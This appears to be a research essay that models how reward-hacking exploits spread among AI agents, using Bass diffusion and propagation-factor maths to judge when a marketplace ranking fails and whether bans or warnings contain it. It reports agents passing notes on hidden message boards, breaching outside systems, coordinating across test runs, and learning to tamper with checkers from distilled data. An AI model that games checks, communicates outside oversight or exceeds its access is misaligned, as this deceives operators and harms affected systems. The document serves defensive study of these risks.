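Some people at OpenAI noticed the first message board, but nobody set out to remove it. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the board as cleared without detection, which is true only of the people in charge. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but says the leaders of the July response didn't know about the board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff responding to an alert on 27 June traced suspicious activity to agents using the board, and decided that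 the evaluation could continue.

The model behind most of the July activity came from training runs like the one in which the first board appeared. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one of those runs, and believes it began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. If so, the tendency to look for other agents was in the model itself, and rebuilding a server couldn't remove it.

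A channel can also preserve an exploit after its discoverer has stopped running. About ten hours after the main board began, its founder sent its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent later directed much of the research into cheating.

The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a second case, from AISI's cybersecurity tests. Copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and they also used accounts that other agents had created. The test's operator didn't own this channel, so resetting a test environment wouldn't erase the traces, and an agent in a later run could find them.

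### A few cheats in the training data

Developers often train a model on another model's solutions, a process called distillation. If some of those solutions are cheats, the new model can learn to cheat without contact with any other agent. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could solve the puzzle honestly, change the puzzle to make it easier, or change the program that checked the answer.

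The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. As is common, they kept every solution that passed the check, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these (roughly 190) were cheats. The filter removed honest failures but kept these cheats because it used the same check they had exploited.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained other models on these examples before applying reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and is rewarded for each pass. Without the examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After training on the examples, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation.

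After seeing the examples, the models cheated close to 0% of the time, so a developer who tested them at that point would have found almost nothing wrong. They started cheating regularly only during reinforcement learning, within the first 100 steps.

Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time. But when the researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B a smaller set of 2,000 examples, 5% of them cheats, it eventually cheated about 80% of the time. Susceptibility also varies between model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that after training on examples of cheating, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models began cheating on other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

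The form of a cheat may help to identify its source. In *Countdown-Code*, the Qwen2.5-7B model that had seen o4-mini's examples cheated almost entirely by changing the check. Qwen2.5-3B learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and all of its cheats changed the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the examples taught a particular method as well as a willingness to cheat. Some of the contrast might also come from the models' different sizes.

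Models can also develop different cheats from similar training, as the Qwen-based and Gemma-based source models did in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same documents, came to favour the same cheat as the Gemma model. A matching cheat is therefore a reason to compare two models' training data, but different cheats don't rule out a common source. The Gemma and Llama models' written reasoning hid or disguised nearly all their cheats.

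A cheat can move from an agent's work into training data when a developer uses a faulty check to decide which work to keep or reward. Muralimohan and colleagues (2026) address this in a workshop paper, *When verification becomes a training signal*. Vaid cites it among studies showing that reward hacking can pass between agents, and notes that its researchers first induced one agent to cheat. In the marketplace, a developer might train next year's sellers on the records of this year's top 100. If some of those records contain false completions, removing the sellers that made them won't remove the cheats from the training data.

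### The same exploit from the same model

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, even when they have many options. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their first code branch the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents chose the same title for their first story.

Models from different developers can also share a weakness because of how they were trained. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* studied tasks in which a model has to work out a general rule from examples. GPT-5 and Olmo3, which had been trained on automatically checked rewards, sometimes took shortcuts that passed the automatic check without finding the rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not been trained this way, took no such shortcuts. In separate experiments, training models against a check that a shortcut could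 satisfy produced the same behaviour, so the training method is probably a cause. An operator therefore can't assume that two sellers found an exploit for unrelated reasons just because their models have different names.

Training may also favour exploits that work on many tasks. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems with a check that accepted one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. A model uses the same internal settings for every problem, so a reward for that answer on one problem makes it more likely on others, and a rejection makes it less likely. In a simplified version of their analysis, the wrong answer gains on the correct one roughly when

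u > V

where u is the share of problems that accept the wrong answer and V is the share of the model's answers that pass the check. If 60% of answers pass, a wrong answer that works on 80% of problems tends to gain ground, and one that works on 10% tends to lose it. As training raises the pass rate to 90%, the first wrong answer starts to lose ground too.

The experiments supported the general pattern. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, the average was 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and 16% when the same wrong answer worked on all 64. The 16% figure is unreliable because it averages ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and the share of wrong answers fell in half of them. When the model learned in larger steps, the share rose in all ten runs. In a control with separate settings for each problem, it made almost no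 difference how many problems a wrong answer worked on. These results suggest that sellers trained on the marketplace's score would more readily learn a trick that fakes any completion than one that works only for a rare type of job.

Isolated copies of a model give a baseline for matching fingerprints, and they can also show how much of an exploit's uptake the base model explains. The copies need the same instructions, tools and number of attempts as the real sellers. If 30 of 100 isolated copies find the exploit and 33% of the real sellers on that model use it, copying explains little of the uptake. If only two of the 100 copies find it, the sellers probably got it from each other, a promoter or another shared source.

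## Estimating how fast an exploit spreads and when the metric fails

Once an operator knows which routes an exploit is taking, a simple growth model can roughly estimate when the metric will stop being useful. For the marketplace, the model suggests that the ranking could fail while nine in ten sellers are still honest.

### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass introduced the model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) to forecast first purchases of new products, and tested it on sales of eleven products. He assumed that when a person first buys a product depends on how many people have already bought it. The same assumption can describe when sellers start using an exploit.

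Each day, every honest seller has some chance of starting. Part of that chance, the discovery rate p, stays the same however many others use the exploit. The rest comes from copying, and equals the copying rate q multiplied by the exploiting share F. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, call these two parts external and internal influence. Only the sellers who are still honest, a share of 1 − F, can start, so the exploiting share grows at the rate

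dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Suppose p is 0.001 a day and q is 0.1 a day. On the first day, about one of the 1,000 sellers discovers the exploit. Once 100 sellers use it, each of the other 900 has a daily chance of starting equal to 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.011, so about ten more start that day, nine of them by copying.

To find how long the exploit takes to reach a given share, put everything that involves F on one side:

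dF / [(p + qF)(1 − F)] = dt

Integrating both sides, starting from the day when nobody used the exploit, gives

t = ln[(1 + qF/p) / (1 − F)] / (p + q)

The time an exploit takes to spread from one share of sellers to another is the difference between the two shares' values of t. At these rates, 3% of sellers use the exploit on day 14 and 10% on day 25, so an operator who discovers it at 3% has about 11 days before it reaches 10%.

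### The top 100 fills long before most sellers cheat

Suppose the exploit always lifts a seller above every honest one. The marketplace shows buyers 100 of its 1,000 sellers, so the list contains only exploiters once F reaches 10%, on day 25. The exploit doesn't reach half the sellers until day 46. A buyer on day 25 can't find an honest seller on the list, but would have a 90% chance of finding one by picking at random from the whole marketplace.

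The score may fail even sooner, because it stops being useful once the list is no better than a random choice. Suppose exploiters finish no jobs, honest sellers finish 70% on average and the best honest sellers finish 95%. On day 14, the list contains 29 exploiters and 71 of the best honest sellers, so its sellers finish about 67% of jobs on average, just below the 68% expected from a random pick. The 10% threshold is therefore a late estimate of failure, but the operator can calculate it without knowing how good the honest sellers are.

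The table shows how the dates change with the two rates. The last column shows how many of the first 100 exploiters didn't copy a peer.

| Scenario | p per day | q per day | Top 100 full | Half of all sellers | Non-copiers among the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.001 | 0.1 | Day 25 | Day 46 | 24 |
| Discovery rate ten times higher | 0.01 | 0.1 | Day 7 | Day 23 | 69 |
| Discovery rate halved | 0.0005 | 0.1 | Day 31 | Day 53 | 15 |
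| Copying rate halved | 0.001 | 0.05 | Day 37 | Day 77 | 36 |

In the starting case, halving the copying rate delays the metric's failure by 12 days, and halving the discovery rate delays it by about 6. But if a tool makes the exploit ten times easier to discover, the metric fails on day 7, and most of the first 100 exploiters discover it themselves.

If the marketplace showed only 20 sellers, exploiters would fill the list sooner, on day 11. All these dates assume that the exploit guarantees a high rank. If it gave sellers only a modest boost, the best honest sellers would keep their places for longer.

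### What promoters, tools and visibility change

Promoters and shared tools mainly raise p, though some promoters also increase copying, for example by publicising satisfied clients. Lilien and colleagues describe an extension of the model in which advertising and price cuts multiply both parts of the chance of adoption. If a promoter's campaign doubled both rates in the marketplace, the list would fill on day 12.

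A software update can raise p so suddenly that a constant rate no longer describes it. If 400 sellers install a faulty job-tracking library evenly over three days, more than 130 start recording false completions on the first day, which is enough to fill the list whatever the copying rate.

Sellers can copy only what they see or hear about, so q should be higher if they can inspect each other's records and lower if the marketplace keeps those records private. A ranking can also make an exploit look more common than it is. When 5% of sellers use it, they occupy half of the top 100, which other sellers may study to learn how to compete. The real copying rate could then be well above the rate the operator measured among sellers who don't look at the list.

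The basic model also assumes that any seller can come into contact with any other and that q never changes. Neither is quite true of the exploits studied so far. In Vaid's networks, agents saw only six neighbours, and in the teams the first accepted cheat had far more effect than the next two. A seller who loses an account may also warn others off the exploit, but the model only allows sellers to encourage each other. It is therefore better for comparing scenarios than for predicting the exact day a metric fails.

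### When copying happens in rounds

In the Bass model nobody gives up the exploit, so its share can only rise. When AI agents learn from the previous agents' work, the share of cheats can also fall from one round to the next, because each new agent starts without the exploit and may not pick it up. Hu and colleagues' propagation factor shows whether that share will grow or shrink when cheats are rare.

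Suppose a small share x of the passing solutions are cheats, and the next agent sees k of these solutions, chosen at random. The chance that one of the k is a cheat is about kx. If the agent adopts the cheat with probability θ after seeing one, it cheats successfully in about kθx of its attempts. It also solves a share u of the tasks without cheating. Cheats therefore make up about kθx/u of the solutions that it passes on. The share has changed from x to Rx, where

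R = kθ/u

Suppose an agent sees five examples and has a 10% chance of adopting a cheat after seeing one. If it solves 40% of tasks honestly, R is 5 × 0.1/0.4 = 1.25, so a 1% share of cheats grows to about 3% after five rounds. If the tasks are easier and it solves 80% of them honestly, with nothing else changed, R is 0.63 and the 1% share falls to about 0.1% after five rounds.

To measure R, Hu and colleagues gave two Gemini models one cheat and four genuine solutions, and counted how often the models cheated. They then measured success with five genuine solutions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, R was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheat came with comments justifying it, and below one without the comments. R was also below one for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set of tasks, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets. These values match how the chains grew or faded.

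The formula also predicted that adding genuine solutions would stop the growth of cheating once they made up about 53% of the candidates. Cheating persisted when their share was 36% and faded when it was 53%. This is a stronger test than fitting the formula to chains that had already run, though it covers only one model and one kind of cheat.

Cheating can still spread when R is below one, because R describes only what happens when cheats are rare. For example, agents might ignore one or two cheats among five examples but copy 90% of the time when they see three or more. When they don't copy, they solve 40% of tasks honestly. R is zero for these agents, and if 10% of solutions are cheats, that share falls to about 2% in the next round. But if half are cheats, the share rises to about 67%. A faulty tool that leads many agents to cheat at once could therefore start a spread that a single cheater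 couldn't.

Chance can also stop an exploit from spreading. Suppose R is 1.25 and an agent passes on 40 honest solutions and one cheat. If the next agent makes 100 attempts, it will produce 1.2 cheats on average, but it has roughly a 30% chance of producing none, which would end the chain.

The formula also assumes that agents never cheat without an example, but a third of the agents in Vaid's teams did. When this happens, new cheaters keep entering the chain even if R is below one, just as the discovery rate keeps adding exploiters in the Bass model.

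### Estimating the rates from early counts

An operator can estimate p and q from regular counts of the sellers using an exploit. In each period, the model predicts that

new exploiters / sellers still honest = p + q × exploiting share

If the operator plots the left-hand side against the exploiting share, the points should lie close to a straight line. Its slope is q and its height at a share of zero is p. Lilien and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't require knowing when the product was launched, which helps an operator who discovers an exploit already in use.

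Suppose one day begins with 20 exploiters, and 3 of the other 980 sellers start using the exploit. A later day begins with 60 exploiters, and 7 of the other 940 sellers start. The daily chance of starting has risen from 0.31% to 0.74% while the exploiting share has risen by 4 percentage points, which gives estimates of about 0.11 for q and 0.0009 for p. These are close to the true rates in the starting case. But if 5 sellers had started on the first day, which could easily happen by chance, the estimates would be about 0.06 for q and 0.004 for p, and the forecast date of failure would move from day 25 to day 16.

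More counts reduce this problem but take time to collect. Neither a perfect straight line nor an accelerating adoption curve proves that sellers are copying each other.

The operator also may not know how many sellers would ever use the exploit. Lilien and colleagues say that estimating this ceiling along with p and q takes at least four counts, and they recommend finding the ceiling some other way, such as by a survey. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) showed that when uptake comes almost entirely from copying, no method can reliably estimate the ceiling from the counts alone until at least two-thirds of the time to peak uptake has passed.

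Their proof shows that the number of adopters an analyst must observe grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the ceiling. For 1,000 sellers, N^(2/3) is 100. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it suggests that the operator may not learn how many sellers will eventually cheat until around the time the top 100 is full.

Baek and colleagues found the same difficulty in US records of flu-like illness. About half of the forecasts they made two-thirds of the way to a season's peak missed its height by more than 50%. When they supplied the true ceiling, almost 90% of the forecasts came within 50%. For Covid-19, they improved early forecasts by estimating ceilings in regions where infections had already peaked and applying them to similar regions. A marketplace operator could similarly estimate a new exploit's ceiling from an earlier one that had stopped spreading.

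The failure date depends much less on the ceiling than the final number of exploiters does. Suppose only 500 of the 1,000 sellers would ever cheat, but the exploit starts off just as fast, with one discovery a day and each exploiter attracting a copier about every ten days. Exploiters would then fill the top 100 on day 26 instead of day 25. Baek and colleagues also found that the copying rate is easier to estimate than the ceiling. An operator should therefore focus on forecasting when the list will fill rather than how many sellers will eventually cheat.

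Early estimates also tend to be biased. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van Den Bulte and Lilien found that the most common fitting method often puts the ceiling close to the last observed count, as if the spread were nearly over. In situations typical of marketing, it can underestimate the ceiling and p by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. Making the model more flexible didn't help. In six real cases, the estimates shifted even more as new data arrived.

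In the marketplace, these three errors would happen to nearly cancel out in the estimate of the failure date. An operator who made all of them would expect the top 100 to fill on day 24, only a day early. But the operator would also overestimate how much copying matters, and might spend money on reducing it that would be better spent on dealing with a promoter or a faulty tool.

The margins of error printed by standard software may not show any of this. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance* gives a way to calculate approximate margins and the sample size needed for a given accuracy. But Boswijk and Franses (2005), in *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model*, found in simulations that two standard approaches seriously overstate their precision. Forecasting a range of dates is safer. For example, if p could be anywhere from 0.0005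 to 0.002 and q from 0.07 to 0.13, the list could fill any time from day 16 to day 40.

### How detection lag hides growth

The calculations so far assume that the operator sees every exploiter immediately. Suppose instead that it takes ten days to investigate a seller and confirm the exploit. On day 25, the operator knows only about the 34 sellers who were using it on day 15. By then 102 sellers are using it, and they already fill the top 100.

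An operator who confirms cases at once but finds only one exploiter in three would also count 34 on day 25. Baek and colleagues show that if a constant fraction of cases in an epidemic is observed, the observed curve has the same transmission rate but levels off at a proportionally lower total. The same is true of the Bass model. If the operator assumes that the count is complete, their estimate of q will be about right, but their estimate of p will be about a third of the true value, and they will forecast failure on day 35, ten days after it has happened.

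A change in the detection rate is harder to handle. If the operator improves its checks halfway through, the count will jump even if no new seller has started cheating, and the jump will look like rapid copying. Dating each case by the seller's first false completion, instead of the day someone confirmed it, helps. Even then, the most recent days will show too few cases, because investigators haven't yet found the latest exploiters.

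Real lags can be much longer than ten days. Home health billing in Miami began to surge around 2002. According to O'Malley and colleagues, the government opened its anti-fraud office there in 2007, and Medicare didn't sharply restrict the unusually large payments involved until 2010. By 2009, Miami-Dade County was receiving nearly half of all such payments nationwide.

OpenAI's agents had used their first message board for more than seven weeks before an outage in early July 2026 led to an investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents had caused the outage by overloading the server. The company therefore investigated because of a server failure, not because its evaluation scores looked suspicious. OpenAI apparently learned that its agents had also broken into Hugging Face only when Hugging Face announced the breach,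 according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). In the marketplace's starting case, a seven-week lag would let the exploit reach 58% of sellers.

### How fast exploits have spread

The table compares observed speeds. Each doubling time is an average over the period shown, calculated from the first and last figures unless the researchers reported one.

| Case | What grew | Observed growth | Average doubling time |
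|---|---|---|---|
| Home health billing in Miami (O'Malley and colleagues) | Spending per Medicare enrollee | $802 to $3,229 from 2002 to 2009 | 3.5 years |
| Paper mills | Suspected articles | Steady growth over several years | 1.5 years |
| BLIPS tax shelter | Buyers | None to 186 in about a year | Unknown |
| Norwegian tax shelter | Share of shareholders using it | 0.1% to 8.2% from mid-June to the end of 2005 | 1 month |
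| Networks of 256 AI agents (Vaid) | Share of agents cheating | 11% to 30% in three rounds | 2 rounds |
| OpenAI's main message board (Wijk and colleagues) | Agents that had posted | 1 to 53 in three hours | Half an hour |

Exploits took hours to spread among AI agents, compared with years among companies and taxpayers, so agents can almost certainly spread them faster. Agents can read each other's work and act on it within minutes, while a clinic has to hire staff and a tax shelter buyer has to sign contracts. But the table can't show how many times faster agents are, because it measures different things in different cases.

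Some of the growth in Miami may have been unrelated to fraud, since spending per enrollee also rose by 71% in regions outside the government's anti-fraud effort. The paper-mill figure counts articles, so one busy mill could raise it without gaining new customers. In Norway, a tax deadline made the exploit spread within a few months, when it might otherwise have taken years.

The figures for AI agents also have problems. Vaid planted a cheater in each network, so the experiment didn't measure how long a first discovery takes. Its rounds also have no fixed length in hours. The message-board figure counts agents that joined a channel, whether or not they used an exploit. It also depends heavily on the period measured. After the first three hours, the number of agents on the board took more than a day to double on average.

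The table also leaves out exploits that never caught on. Lilien and colleagues warn that forecasts based on similar past products overestimate sales because the available data come from successful products. Likewise, an operator who borrows a rate from well-known exploits will probably overestimate how fast a typical one spreads. Early counts from the operator's own metric are a better guide, despite their errors.

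The operator has to compare these rates with its own speed of response. If p and q in the marketplace were 0.001 and 0.1 per hour instead of per day, the top 100 would take 25 hours to fill. An operator that needed ten days to confirm the first case would do so about nine days after the ranking had failed.

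## Deciding whether to contain the early discoverers

If the operator notices the exploit on day 20 of the marketplace's starting case, 61 sellers are already using it, and exploiters will fill the top 100 in about five days. How long banning them would delay this depends on how many the operator can catch and how soon other sellers would discover the exploit anyway.

### What one round of bans buys

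If the operator bans all 61 exploiters on day 20 and newcomers who haven't learned the exploit replace them, the marketplace is back where it was on day 0. In the Bass model, the list then fills on day 45 instead of day 25, a delay of 20 days. If the operator catches only 90% of the exploiters, six remain, about as many as there were on day 5, and the delay is about 15 days.

| Sellers banned on day 20 | Exploiters left | Top 100 full |
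|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | Day 25 |
| The 17 who had started by day 10 | 44 | Day 28 |
| The 20 who didn't copy a peer | 41 | Day 28 |
| 90% of exploiters | 6 | Day 40 |
| All 61 | 0 | Day 45 |

Banning only the early discoverers does little to slow the spread. Of the 61 sellers using the exploit on day 20, about 20 found it without copying a peer. Banning only those 20 delays the spread by about three days, because sellers can learn from a copier as easily as from a discoverer. An operator that takes ten days to confirm each case does no better, because on day 20 it knows only about the 17 sellers who had started by day 10, and the other 44 keep spreading the exploit.

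Bans delay an exploit much longer when discovery is rare. If each seller's chance of discovering it, p, is 0.00001 a day, 1,000 sellers make one discovery every 100 days on average. If every exploiter were banned, it would take about 100 days for someone to find the exploit again and about six more weeks for it to spread back to 61 sellers.

But the operator has to catch all the early exploiters. In the starting case, missing one shortens the delay by about a day, since sellers discover the exploit about once a day anyway. When discovery is rare, missing one eliminates the whole 100-day delay, because other sellers can start copying the one that was missed at once.

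These figures also depend on the banned sellers staying out. If their owners could return as cheaply as the fake reviewers on ERC-8004, they would bring the exploit back, and the bans would have almost no effect.

### Removing exploiters as they appear

Continual removal does more than a single round of bans. If the operator removes a share r of the current exploiters each day, and honest newcomers again replace them, the exploiting share changes at the rate

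dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − rF

The share settles at the level where new exploiters appear as fast as existing ones are removed. With p at 0.001 and q at 0.1, it settles near 2% if r is 0.15 a day, but near 51% if r is 0.05 a day.

The difference is so large because removal has to outpace copying. With 15% removed a day, an exploiter lasts about seven days on average and attracts fewer than one copier. With 5% removed a day, it lasts 20 days and attracts about two, so the exploit keeps spreading until few honest sellers are left to copy it. The list still fills, on day 38. The tipping point is near r = q. With removal at exactly 0.1 a day, the exploiting share settles at 9.5%, which is barely low enough to keep the list from filling.

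Fast removal also takes fewer bans. Once the share has settled, the operator bans about three sellers a day at the faster rate and about 25 a day at the slower one. At the faster rate, the list is still useful, though less so than before. Under the completion rates assumed earlier, sellers on the list would finish about 76% of jobs, compared with 69% for sellers picked at random.

Even fast removal can fail if discovery is frequent. If a new tool raised the discovery rate p to 0.01, removing 15% of exploiters a day would still leave the exploiting share at 14%, which is enough to fill the list.

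Mistaken bans are another limit. If a daily check wrongly flagged 1% of honest sellers, the operator would ban about ten honest sellers a day to catch three exploiters. A check accurate enough for a single round of bans may therefore be far too inaccurate to run every day.

### How often others find the same flaw

The best measurements of repeated discovery concern software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider manipulate a computer. Governments sometimes keep a vulnerability secret so that they can use it, and the risk depends on how likely someone else is to find it. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, almost all rated high or critical, and found that 12.7% were also reported by a second, independent source. The rate was 10.8% for the browser Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. It was 3.5% for the encryption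 library OpenSSL, but that figure is based on two cases out of 57.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) gives a lower estimate, based on a private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. CyberScoop reports that outsiders had found about 0.87% of a given stock after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

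The studies counted different things. In a talk on the research, Ablon defined the collision rate as the percentage of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose, so a criminal who found a flaw and used it without disclosing it wouldn't count. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to the software's maker, including reports from the maker's own staff and testing tools. People who search the same product with similar tools are likely to find the same flaws, whereas the flaws in a private collection may have been harder to find.

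Both methods probably miss some cases. Once a maker has issued a fix, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again. Records are also incomplete. Two teams found the OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for about three years, but OpenSSL credits only one of them in its records.

The marketplace's rare-discovery case assumes faster rediscovery than either study found. With one discovery every 100 days on average, there is a 26% chance that someone finds the exploit again within 30 days. Herr and colleagues found corresponding figures of 6.9% for Chrome flaws and 13.9% for Android flaws. If an exploit were as hard to find as these flaws, banning all its users could delay its return by well over 100 days. The comparison is loose, though, because nobody knows how many people were searching for each flaw.

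An operator who confirms that two sellers found an exploit independently should expect more discoveries than an average rate would suggest. Only 10.8% of all the Chrome flaws had a duplicate report, but about 20% of those with one had more than one, probably because some flaws are easier to find.

### Why agents on one model may find it again

The first version of Herr and colleagues' study overstated the rate for Chrome, partly because it included duplicates from Google's automated testing system, which had found the same flaw repeatedly. The researchers removed these because one tool finding a flaw ten times isn't ten independent discoveries. But a marketplace operator needs to count such repeats, because a newcomer that runs on the same model as the seller it replaces may find the same exploit for the same reasons.

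In that case the assumption behind the ban calculations fails, because the newcomer, though honest on arrival, may have a much higher discovery rate than other sellers' average. Copies of one model can fail together, so the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from another family. A monitor built on the sellers' own model could plausibly accept the same bad reasoning.

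How often agents discover the same exploit on their own also depends on their instructions. When the instructions promised to accept any code that passed the tests, a third of the agents in Vaid's teams cheated before they had anyone to copy, but few did without that promise. A ban could be worthwhile at the lower rate, but at the higher rate, replacing every exploiter in a marketplace of 1,000 agents with a fresh copy of the model would soon produce hundreds more exploiters. Before banning anyone, the operator can give isolated copies of the model the marketplace's real instructions and see how many cheat.

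### Rejecting a cheat, reversing its approval and warning others

Users who have seen a cheat can still copy it after its discoverer is removed. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The cheats' code stayed in the shared record, nearly always labeled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there (34%) went on to cheat, compared with 7% of agents on the same model that worked alone. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

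When the record said that a cheat had been accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. Because the line reported both the reversal and the penalty, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Warnings from honest agents were more effective in some settings. The table shows how cheating changed when agents received them.

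| Where the warning appeared | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Note in the record, cheat accepted | 96% | 93% |
| Team chat, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| Team chat, one cheater among six teammates | 76% | 15% after one warning, 3% after two |
| Networks of 256 agents, after three rounds | 30% | 12% |

The chat warnings identified the faulty test and stated the rule against cheating on it. The note in the record only explained why one honest agent had stopped work, so its wording may have been as much of a problem as its position.

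The timing of a warning also mattered. After a chat warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. Vaid concludes that a warning should reach the team before the system accepts the work. In the marketplace, a warning would probably deter far fewer sellers once they had seen exploiters climb into the top 100.

The network result is encouraging because the warnings almost stopped cheating from growing beyond its first-round level of 11%. But Vaid had planted honest agents that made up a quarter of each network, and few operators could arrange for that many reliable users to speak up.

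Admitting that the metric was flawed also reduced copying. When a note above the accepted code said that the visible test was known to be faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% in GPT-5.6 Terra. It fell less, from 95% to 81%, in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. Copying changed little when the record was described as being for information only.

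If a chat warning also cut copying by two-thirds among marketplace sellers, issuing it on day 20 without any bans would delay the failure by about a week. Combining it with a ban on all 61 exploiters would delay the failure until day 66, which is 41 days later than with no action. That is a longer delay than the two measures would produce separately, because slower copying helps most when few sellers have the exploit. The calculation is only illustrative, since Vaid measured responses to a single visible cheat, not a daily copying rate.

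### Near-immunity from a standing warning

Another experiment found a much stronger effect. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that spread because agents that adopt them urge others to do the same. In one setting, pairs of agents exchanged messages, and the system then erased everything except their files. An idea could continue down the chain only if an agent wrote it into a file and raised it with the next agent.

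The researchers then added a short paragraph to the agents' standing instructions, warning them about patterns of thought that promote their own spread. Infection fell almost to zero. The warning still worked when the researchers bred new versions of the ideas to overcome it, and some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the idea from their own instructions.

An exploit would probably be harder to stop this way. The ideas in these experiments gave an agent no benefit, and many included demands to copy and forward them, which a warned agent could easily recognise. An exploit raises an agent's score and can look like ordinary work. Vaid's agents all had standing instructions that prohibited the cheat, yet nearly all of those that saw an accepted example copied it. Both results could hold if a general warning protects agents against suspicious requests but not against a colleague's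 successful code.

*Mind Viruses* offers better support for looking at where an idea is stored. Agents that had written the idea into their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of encounters, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in another file. The latter often ignored the file or never mentioned the idea. After removing an exploiter, an operator should check shared instructions first, since every later agent reads them. Clearing a channel may only interrupt the spread, as OpenAI found when its agents rebuilt their message board.

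In a team of six, the idea also spread much less when the first infected agent could contact only one teammate, which had to pass it to the rest. Papadopoulos and colleagues had developed the ideas in teams where every agent could contact every other, so versions developed for the restricted network might have spread more.

### When enforcement reaches other users

Acting against one user can also deter others. In early 2015, the IRS and economists tested this on 12,172 US firms that appeared to be falling behind on employment tax, which includes the tax that employers withhold from wages. They randomly assigned each firm to a visit from a revenue officer, an informational letter or no contact. Firms that still looked risky the next quarter received the same treatment again.

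Visits raised a firm's payments by an average of $3,686 in the following quarter and $10,233 over a year. Letters made firms slightly more likely to pay something in the first quarter, but had no clear effect on the average amount.

The economists also followed firms that shared a tax preparer with a visited firm. Such firms might pay late for other reasons, since some preparers attract struggling clients. The economists therefore compared firms with the same number of links to firms in the experiment, so that only chance determined whether a linked firm had received a visit.

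In the first two quarters, the effect on these other clients was small and could have been chance, but by the fourth quarter each firm was paying $243 more than it otherwise would have. A visited firm shared its preparer with 23 others on average, so their extra payments over the year totaled about $12,258, more than the visit had raised directly. A visit cost the IRS about $220.

The evidence for this spillover is weaker than the evidence for the direct effect. Part of the total comes from quarters when the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The economists also tested several other kinds of tie, including shared preparation companies and postal areas, and found no reliable increase in total payments through them. With that many comparisons, one positive result could be partly luck. But the delay makes sense if preparers passed on the news when they next spoke to their clients.

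Late payment differs from an exploit because a firm doesn't need to learn how to pay late. The experiment shows that news of enforcement can spread through a shared adviser, as news of a tax shelter can, but that it may spread slowly. A deterrent that takes nine months to reach a seller's peers would be useless against an exploit that fills the top 100 in 25 days, though it might help against one that spreads like the billing surge in Miami.

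### Well-connected users and the risk of publicity

If the operator can act against only a few exploiters, it should usually start with those followed by the most other sellers. Suppose ten exploiters have 50 followers each and the other 51 have five each. If copying is proportional to the number of followers, those ten cause about two-thirds of it. Banning them on day 20 would delay the failure by five or six days, compared with less than two days for banning ten at random. This assumes that later exploiters have an average number of followers.

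The advantage of choosing well-connected users shrinks if everyone can see the same examples. An exploiter in the top 100 may be visible to the whole marketplace even if it has few followers. A seller that follows several exploiters may still copy the rest after the operator bans some of them. Choosing well-connected users therefore works best when users learn of the exploit mainly through their ties and few have more than one source.

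Punishing exploiters publicly can also reveal to others that an exploit exists. Suppose the operator bans all 61 exploiters on day 20 and explains why, and the announcement leads 20 honest sellers to work out the exploit and start using it. The marketplace then has as many exploiters as it had on day 11, so the bans have set the spread back by nine days instead of 20. If 61 sellers respond this way, the bans haven't set it back at all.

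This risk is greatest when discovery is rare, which is also when bans would otherwise delay the spread most. If sellers are discovering an exploit every day, an announcement reveals little that they wouldn't soon find out. But if one discovery takes 100 days, a careless announcement can lead as many sellers to the exploit as several years of searching would.

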